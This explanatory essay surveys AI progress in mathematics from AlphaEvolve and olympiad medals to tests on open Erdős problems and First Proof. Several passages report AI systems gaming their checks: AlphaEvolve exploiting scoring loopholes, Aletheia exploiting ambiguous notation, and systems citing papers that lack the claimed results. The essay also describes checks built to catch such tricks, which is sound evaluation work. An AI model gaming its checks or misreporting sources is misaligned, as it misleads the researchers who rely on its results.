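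AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen discovered how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method that used fewer and worked on both ordinary numbers and blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, with the help of complex numbers.

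The saving compounds for larger matrices because the method is applied again to the smaller blocks within each block. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns involves six levels of blocks, so the new method needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that adjusts a list of numbers until they describe a valid method of multiplication. A new version of the program scored higher if it found a method with fewer multiplications, or if it found an equally good one from a larger share of random starting points, so AlphaEvolve could make progress long before it broke a record. To exclude small numerical errors, the scoring program rounded every number in the list to the nearest whole or half number. After 15 rounds of edits, the successful program chose its starting values differently, added random noise and penalised entries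 far from whole or half numbers. These techniques are common in machine learning, and the achievement was finding a combination that worked.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the result was worth much. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he pointed out that the method multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and that each complex multiplication takes three real ones. In the same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a method without complex numbers, which resolved that objection. A later version, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), combines the 48 multiplications with 204 additions and other simple steps, but nobody has yet shown that it runs faster on actual hardware.

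Davis's other objection was that theorists already had much better methods for extremely large matrices. The number of steps in AlphaEvolve's method grows as about n^2.79 for matrices with n rows, compared with about n^2.37 for the best theoretical methods at the time, which are useless in practice. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the theoretical exponent to 2.371177 in August 2026, and predicted that any large improvement would probably require new mathematical ideas. Three months later, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), an OpenAI model proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

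### How often AlphaEvolve succeeded

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the known answers may be impossible to improve. But these problems were exactly the kind AlphaEvolve was built for. Tao and another mathematician, Javier Gómez-Serrano, had suggested most of the ones it improved on and advised on how to present them to the system.

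Most of the improvements were small. In an Erdős problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, AlphaEvolve lowered the upper limit from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Another problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, and the answer could still be anything up to 868. Davis noted that in one of the papers behind the earlier record, the result was a by-product of a general study of symmetry. He suspected that this approach was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. He acknowledged that he was not a mathematician, but the comparison seems fair. The 593-sphere arrangement is correct and new, but it is of modest importance and contains no obvious idea for others to use.

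AlphaEvolve's engineering results probably had more practical value. A short formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made them 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI partly automated AI research here, which Davidson had expected to happen relatively early. But Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of self-improvement took months.

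Davis also complained that DeepMind had published only the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. A larger study later that year, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025), reported on all 67 problems the team tried, even those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Mathematicians had already solved some of the 67, so the proportion of new records isn't a success rate on open problems.

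The study is most useful for its account of what people contributed. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, and beating the published record for one inequality cost a few dollars in language-model calls. But experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. In one experiment, the team looked for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points existed, which is far more when q is large. With this hint, which researchers on an open problem don't usually have, AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually found several such sets.

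The team also had to guard against loopholes. For example, if the scoring program tested whether a function was never negative by checking only some points, AlphaEvolve might produce a function that was negative everywhere else. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. By contrast, Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem, perhaps partly because they knew the system well and mostly chose problems that already came with a number to improve.

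Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but nobody had spent the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### What narrow systems show about difficulty

Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would take 1e32 effective FLOP. AlphaFold 2 took less than 1e22. Even with a generous allowance for differences in algorithms, solving a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century took many orders of magnitude less compute than Davidson's estimate. This clearly confirms Moravec's warning, and it shows that at least some discoveries are no harder to automate than routine expert work.

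Program search is a less clear case, because FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed no training of their own but depended on language models that were expensive to train. How good the model has to be varies with the problem. FunSearch's results didn't depend much on the choice of model. In the follow-up study, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to do equally well on an easy inequality, but it cost less overall because it was at least 15 times cheaper per word. On the harder problem about points in a finite plane, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. More inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model, can therefore make up for less training on some problems but not all.

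These figures exclude the work people did beforehand. AlphaFold 2 learned from the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. If each took half a year to determine, that would be 50,000 years of laboratory work. An AI system starting from the beginning would need those experiments too, and no amount of training compute would replace them. AlphaFold is therefore weak evidence against the claim that science depends on experiments and tacit skill, because biologists had already used their skill to produce the data. They had also agreed on the question and set up a fair contest to judge the answers.

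Mathematicians did similar work for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, choosing the problems, writing the scoring programs, often suggesting an approach, and interpreting the results. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light called AlphaEvolve the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose language models. Davis said "general-purpose" was the exact opposite of the truth. Both have a point, because Krenn was describing the language model and Davis was describing the problems the whole system could handle. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, places AlphaEvolve somewhere between brute force and later language-model agents. A trained model selects what to try next, which makes otherwise impossible searches feasible, but the search stays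 within a narrow space that people fixed in advance.

For the cap set problem, the search was plausibly the hard part and the preparation trivial, because the question was already famous and a few lines of code can count the points in a set and check for lines. But most research can't be scored this way. A historian or cell biologist who could write down a formula for a good result would already have done much of the work. For these fields, AlphaEvolve's success shows only that one stage of research can be easy once the others are finished.

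An automatic checker doesn't guarantee success either. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most leading models scored under 10%, although two OpenAI models found three new results each. Some of the problems are presumably hard for machines as well as for people, even though their answers are easy to check. Checkability can therefore explain why certain discoveries came early, but we can't use it to predict how much compute the rest will take.

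The narrow systems also don't show whether AI could do the preparation itself, because nobody designed them to try. Wang and colleagues provide a little evidence that AI could do some of this work. They had AI agents search the literature for suitable open problems and compile a long list, which human experts then narrowed to the final set.

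## Olympiad proofs and the short step to research problems

FunSearch's developers had left out theorem proving, but other teams worked on it and measured their progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of six. Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day, or an average of 90 minutes per problem. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete written proof. About 8% of contestants win gold.

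Olympiad problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Liu compares the contests to chess, because the syllabus is fixed, there is a large archive of past problems to train on, and every problem is sure to have a solution. The organisers already know that solution, so an AI that finds it has not made a discovery.

### From geometry to a silver medal

DeepMind's first success was in geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction program with a language model. The deduction program applies fixed rules to list everything that follows from the given facts. If the list doesn't include the desired conclusion, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the deduction program tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at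 B and C, the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, and the deduction program can then finish the proof.

Choosing the extra point is the hard part because there are infinitely many candidates. Very few human proofs were available in a format suitable for training, so the team ran the deduction program on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and collected 100 million theorems with proofs. About nine million of these needed an extra point. The team trained the language model only on these generated proofs.

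AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10. GPT-4, writing whole proofs in English, solved none. But AlphaGeometry's deduction program could solve 14 without the language model, and 18 with rules that people had written for adding points. The 30 problems excluded about a quarter of those eligible, because the team couldn't express them in AlphaGeometry's restricted language. AlphaGeometry's proof for a 2004 problem didn't use one of the assumptions, so it proved a slightly more general theorem than the contest asked for, which was arguably a very minor discovery.

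In July 2024 DeepMind entered the whole contest with an improved AlphaGeometry and a new system, AlphaProof. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Mathematicians have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in English, so AlphaProof had to produce most of its own training material. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a Gemini model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

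AlphaProof then searched for a sequence of Lean steps that would prove or disprove each statement. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the model more likely to use those steps again, and the improved model could attempt harder statements. DeepMind had used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, AlphaZero, to master chess and Go, and here Lean's check of a proof replaced the result of a game. AlphaProof trained this way for weeks before the contest and continued during it. It created variations of each contest problem and learned from the ones it could prove until it solved the original.

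The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved a problem that only five of the 609 contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped grade the answers, said one non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought AI could do. However, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

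### Prose proofs in 2025

At the next olympiad, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with a general-purpose model, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The team had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI's model worked without the internet or mathematical software. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people who worked on it, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours instead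 of minutes brought surprising gains (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025).

Publicly available models at the time did much worse. The best scored slightly under 40%, according to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems before the answers can get into their training data. Even that score took a lot of inference compute, because the model wrote 32 solutions for each attempt and chose the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

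The change from Lean to prose is evidence about whether ease of checking determines what AI can learn. AlphaProof needed an automatic checker for every step. No program can reliably check a prose proof, although experts usually agree about whether it is right. Hsu pointed out that earlier reasoning models were good mainly at problems with one numerical answer. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that reliability was the real achievement of that summer, since both models could submit only one answer per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Training could therefore work for tasks at least a little beyond those a computer can verify.

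### The problem that defeated both models

Both 2025 models failed on Problem 6. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The tiles can be any size but can't overlap. The answer is 2,112, compared with 4,048 for the obvious approach of leaving a diagonal uncovered. A 4-by-4 grid shows how to improve on the diagonal, which takes six tiles there. Five are enough if one 2-by-2 tile sits in the middle and four dominoes surround it like the blades of a pinwheel. For the full grid, proving that no arrangement uses fewer than 2,112 tiles is harder than finding one that uses 2,112.

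Only six of the 630 contestants solved the problem and 569 scored zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). No language model even found the right number. OpenAI's model gave no answer, which its developer Alex Wei counted as progress because models often give wrong answers confidently.

The failure seemed significant because Problem 6 was the only one that clearly required a new idea. Epoch AI found that the other five could mostly be solved by applying obvious approaches carefully. The coach of the US team rated those five between 5 and 25 for difficulty and Problem 6 at 50. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, so the gold medals didn't show that general-purpose models had caught up with it. The failure gave people who doubted that these models could be creative a good example,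 but Epoch AI more cautiously concluded that failing at such a hard problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Even within one exam, a problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for the models. The easiest problem concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can solve it by noticing that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing that side leaves a smaller version of the same problem. None of the publicly available models solved it, and the two gold-level models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish what a person can see in the diagram.

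A year later, at the 2026 contest in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported an AI score of 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Xiaohongshu, whose app is called RedNote in English, said that it submitted its answers to the IMO's graders and allowed no human intervention. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the lightest in a family of three. The investor Deedy Das gave the questions to four other models and reported that all of them scored 42.

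The threshold for gold fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so the 2026 exam was probably no easier than the one before. The software company Cline tested how cheaply a model could reach that threshold. In its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored 30 points using 12 cents' worth of computing.

### What forecasters expected

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win olympiad gold under contest conditions by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet, though neither had thought gold was likely.

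Christiano proposed that the winner should gain credibility in proportion to the probabilities. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, and Christiano would have gained only about 10%. Some readers thought doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

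He had also written in advance how an AI gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected to change them less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem.

Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025. His rule for identifying that problem, set in advance, favoured combinatorics, and in both 2024 and 2025 it picked a combinatorics problem that no AI solved. AlphaProof did solve the problem that contestants found hardest in 2024, but it exceeded the time limit. A former olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest had warned in a comment on Christiano's post that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. In a year like 2015, he wrote, a specialised program might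 score 35 without being remotely able to solve that year's Problem 6. As he had warned, programs scored 35 in 2025 without solving the hardest problem, but they weren't specialised.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a large 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off.

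### The case against reading much into gold

Many mathematicians thought the 2025 results were little evidence that AI could do research. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl pointed out that an olympiad takes nine hours, while a research problem can take nine years. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and been "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that contest skills are far from the most important ones in research, and called Eric Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

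There are good reasons to expect a large difference between olympiad and research problems. An olympiad contestant knows that a solution exists and that a talented teenager can find it in an afternoon, so an approach that leads to 20 pages of calculation is probably wrong. A researcher can't make that inference, because the statement may be false, true but out of reach of existing methods, or, as Liu notes, impossible to settle from the usual axioms. Liu adds that techniques from old contest problems tend to work on new ones, but a technique that settled one research problem often fails on the next.

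Contest proofs are also short. A research proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong lemma invalidates every result that depends on it. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, roughly 1,300 times as long as the average olympiad problem takes. If the horizon-length argument held fully, training a model on projects of that length would take about 1,000 times as much compute.

In a July 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Daniel Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. He listed long context, planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as likely obstacles. He observed that these also prevent AI from doing many ordinary jobs, which implies that AI might become capable of research and routine expert work at about the same time. Litt added that developers might soon remove some of the obstacles,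 or might already have done so.

### From gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians who had considered AI too unreliable began to experiment with it after the olympiad. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, started asking ChatGPT about a question from 1983, whether a widely used method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down or can overshoot forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked each attempt himself, whereas the gold-level models had checked their own work on easier problems. He kept the correct parts and fed them back to ChatGPT. He had a proof for a simplified case after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. He told Quanta Magazine that the result would merit publication in a top optimisation journal, though it wasn't especially creative.

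More famous results followed:

- May 2026, ten months after gold: an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- November 2026, sixteen months after gold: Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

These dates refute the view that AI at olympiad level was still many years from important research. Schmidt may have been somewhat early, but his prediction was not a "fantasy". Litt had at least allowed that the obstacles might soon be overcome. The dates also count against applying the horizon-length argument in full, since at Davidson's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute would have grown less than fivefold by May 2026.

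These two results don't refute the distinction between contests and research. Developers trained new models after July 2025 and ran them for longer, and the particular models that won gold may have been no more useful to a research mathematician than Buzzard was at 18. Both results also answered questions that people had already posed, and two successes don't show how many other problems AI failed to solve.

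The lag does show that how people usually progress in mathematics is a bad guide to how AI will. A student who wins gold normally needs years of training to produce any research, but AI settled a famous conjecture within a year of winning gold. The unit distance result came two months before the first perfect AI scores at the olympiad, although a contest held every July can't show exactly when models became capable of a perfect score.

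## Controlled tests on unsolved problems: the Erdős list and First Proof

AI companies seldom disclose how many problems their models failed to solve. Terence Tao complained about this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians: "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers often can't find out how many attempts a result took, how much computing it used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Without a count of the failures, nobody can calculate what share of the attempted problems the models solved.

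Published papers have the same bias. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched nearly 33,000 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for disclosures that AI had contributed to the mathematics. The papers with such disclosures discuss 717 named open problems, and their authors report that 71% of these are now fully solved. The 71% doesn't measure how often AI succeeds, because few people write a paper about a problem that they and an AI failed to solve.

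A fairer test fixes the list of problems in advance and counts every failure. Several teams ran such tests in 2026, and the success rates ranged from under 1% to 90%.

### Open problems with published answers

An episode in October 2025 had made it obvious that checking earlier literature is important. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, hadn't known about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

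Erdős posed his questions over a long career and in many obscure sources, so "open" on the website often meant only that Bloom knew of no answer. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had that label. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave a more accurate account of GPT-5's work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They reported that they had located existing solutions to the ten problems and found notable partial progress on ten others. This wasn't discovery, but it was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on questions that someone had already answered.

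Google DeepMind then tried 700 of the conjectures marked open (Feng 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Its agent, Aletheia, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose. An AI checker discarded most of the unpromising answers, and human experts judged the rest. The team found answers to 13 problems. Eight were already in the literature and five appear to be new, although Liu counts four new ones.

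Either way, fewer than 1% of the 700 conjectures got a new solution. This is only a rough success rate on open problems, because others among the 700 may also have had published answers, and the AI checker may have rejected some correct proofs. The experts found it harder to establish whether a solution was new than whether it was right. Many of Aletheia's proofs were technically correct but worthless, because it had misread the question or exploited ambiguous notation. The team thought the right specialist could have solved most of the problems Aletheia solved.

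In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean. The team ran it on all 353 Erdős problem statements that contributors to an open library had translated into Lean, and it settled nine (2.5%). It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. It succeeded mostly in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library of existing mathematics is well developed.

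Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine Erdős statements belong to seven problems, of which AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved only four. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set of numbers without specifying which of several definitions applies. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

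### Unpublished lemmas

When an AI fails on an open problem, nobody knows whether the problem was solvable. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using ten questions that eleven mathematicians had answered in their own research but had not yet published or discussed online, so no model could have read the answers. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Answering one of these questions isn't strictly a novel discovery, but the model has to do the same work as if nobody knew the answer.

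The organisers released the questions in February 2026 and the answers about a week later. They didn't grade the attempts or control how much people helped the AI systems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and concluded that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had first believed a sixth was too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested strategies and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. It calls for a more rigorous experiment.

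The organisers ran the second round themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Several leading models had failed to solve any of the ten in preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes. Four systems then had 24 hours to work without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results.

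Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions much as they would for a journal. They didn't know which system had written which solution, because the organisers had given the systems animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution, and the organisers combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix the error without a second review. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems, solutions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

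For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether a system would solve it. A question about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken its contributors four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had solved a geometry problem in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

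The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted and joined end to end into a Möbius band. The question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he posed a variant to which his theorem didn't directly apply. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two kept the labels from his diagrams without citing his paper.

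Keeping the answers unpublished therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of earlier literature. Schwartz's problem supports the view that models recombine what they have read, though the heat equation counts somewhat against it. Human mathematicians also often adapt a known proof to a new setting, but they are supposed to cite it.

The referees also found that the systems tended to explain routine steps at length and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the systems as useful but deeply flawed assistants.

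Systems did much better in the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, a harness that an academic team had also entered in June, got nine right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the main model ProofCouncil used, got seven right on its own, and every problem was solved by at least one system. The comparison between rounds is only approximate because the problems were different, but the October round allowed longer human proofs.

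This time wrong answers lost marks, so the systems had a reason to leave a problem blank. Anthropic's Siege, a harness running on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none right, despite using about $2,000 of computing. Citations had improved but were still weak. The referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

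### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof shows how well AI can prove results that specialists recently proved in a few pages. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom wanted to test AI on problems that specialists had failed to solve. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, also addresses Tao's complaints about undisclosed failures, costs and human guidance. They added the complaint that developers don't test different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell when AI first became able to solve them.

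Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his website and chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had found it, would be worthy of a high-level journal. He picked 65 problems, and the benchmark splits two of them into separate conjectures, for a total of 68. One of these two asks how many colours are needed to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is five, six or seven (unless their usual axioms can't settle it), so each number has its own conjecture. Bloom acknowledged that his choice was personal and leaned towards his favourite topics.

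Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has mathematical software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access or human help. It must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program, Comparator, then checks the proof in a sealed environment and rejects any proof that changes the statement, redefines one of its terms or assumes the result.

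A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, also settled none.

One of the two is about prime factors. If you add every pair from a set of n different whole numbers, some primes will divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that there are at least about log n such primes, ignoring constant factors, and Erdős later asked whether their number must grow faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra proved that there are at least about √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. The proof is fairly short and uses only elementary methods.

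The other was a disproof about infinite networks of points and links in which linked points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very nearly two-colourable. GPT-6 Astra showed that if the parts are close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole network.

These two attempts cost $218 and $247. A company that announced only the successes could truthfully report that its model solves important open problems for less than $250 each. But each of the 66 failures used up its budget too:

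68 attempts × $300 ÷ 2 solutions = $10,200 per solution

Adamczewski and Bloom made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it settled five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. They don't treat the five as a benchmark score, because they tried some conjectures more often than others.

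One of the three additional results settles what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It asks about sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. It had first found a disproof during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, which was over the limit.

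Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. A model might find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean. If the argument relies on a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks, the model must also prove that theorem, which can cost more than finding the argument. All 66 failures ended at the spending limit, so the score doesn't show whether a model had made no progress or was halfway through writing up a proof. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply another famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often regard such a result as settling the question.

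### Neglected problems and hard problems

Bloom had criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress, because the problems on it vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort mathematicians have put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website drew attention to them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Liu cites problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

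AI has also solved problems that had resisted serious effort. Bloom names three that it solved before he made his selection, including the unit distance conjecture. All three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. He calls these solutions a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research.

Mathematicians can work on a problem for a long time and still miss an easy route to a solution. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 concerns how many links a network needs before it must contain every possible tree of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and one collection of Erdős's problems called it among the most tantalising in its field. Bloom calls GPT-6 Astra's proof, one of its five successes, "surprisingly short and elegant". The proof counts the possible orderings of the points in two ways and compares the totals, which required no elaborate new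 theory.

The cost of solving a problem is a better guide to how hard it is for a machine than the problem's age or fame. The June figures below cover the nine problems that ProofCouncil attempted, since a technical fault kept it from answering the tenth. The June scores come from *ProofCouncil* (2026), and the other scores and all the spending figures come from the organisers of each test.

| Test in 2026 | System | Solved | Cost per solution |
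|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, single prompt | 4 of 9 | $26 |
| First Proof, June | ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $530 |
| First Proof, October | GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | 7 of 10 | $5 |
| First Proof, October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $210 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 limit | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | $10,200 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 68 | over $44,000 |

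A solution from GPT-6 Astra cost about 2,000 times as much on Bloom's hard problems as on First Proof's lemmas. This is partly because First Proof accepts proofs in prose, while FrontierMath Erdős requires Lean. But costs also rise steeply within a single test. In October, GPT-6 Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each, while ProofCouncil got two more problems right for about $1,850 more.

Mathematical discoveries therefore vary widely in difficulty. By late 2026, AI could cheaply prove most results of the kind that take a specialist days or weeks, and it had solved many neglected problems, but it still failed on more than 90% of the problems that Bloom considered hardest and most interesting. A success rate for "open problems" depends mainly on which problems are on the list. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI later ran a model on 4,000 open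 problems and reported solving 372, or 9%. Bloom's 3% also depends on his list, which excludes every problem AI had already solved.

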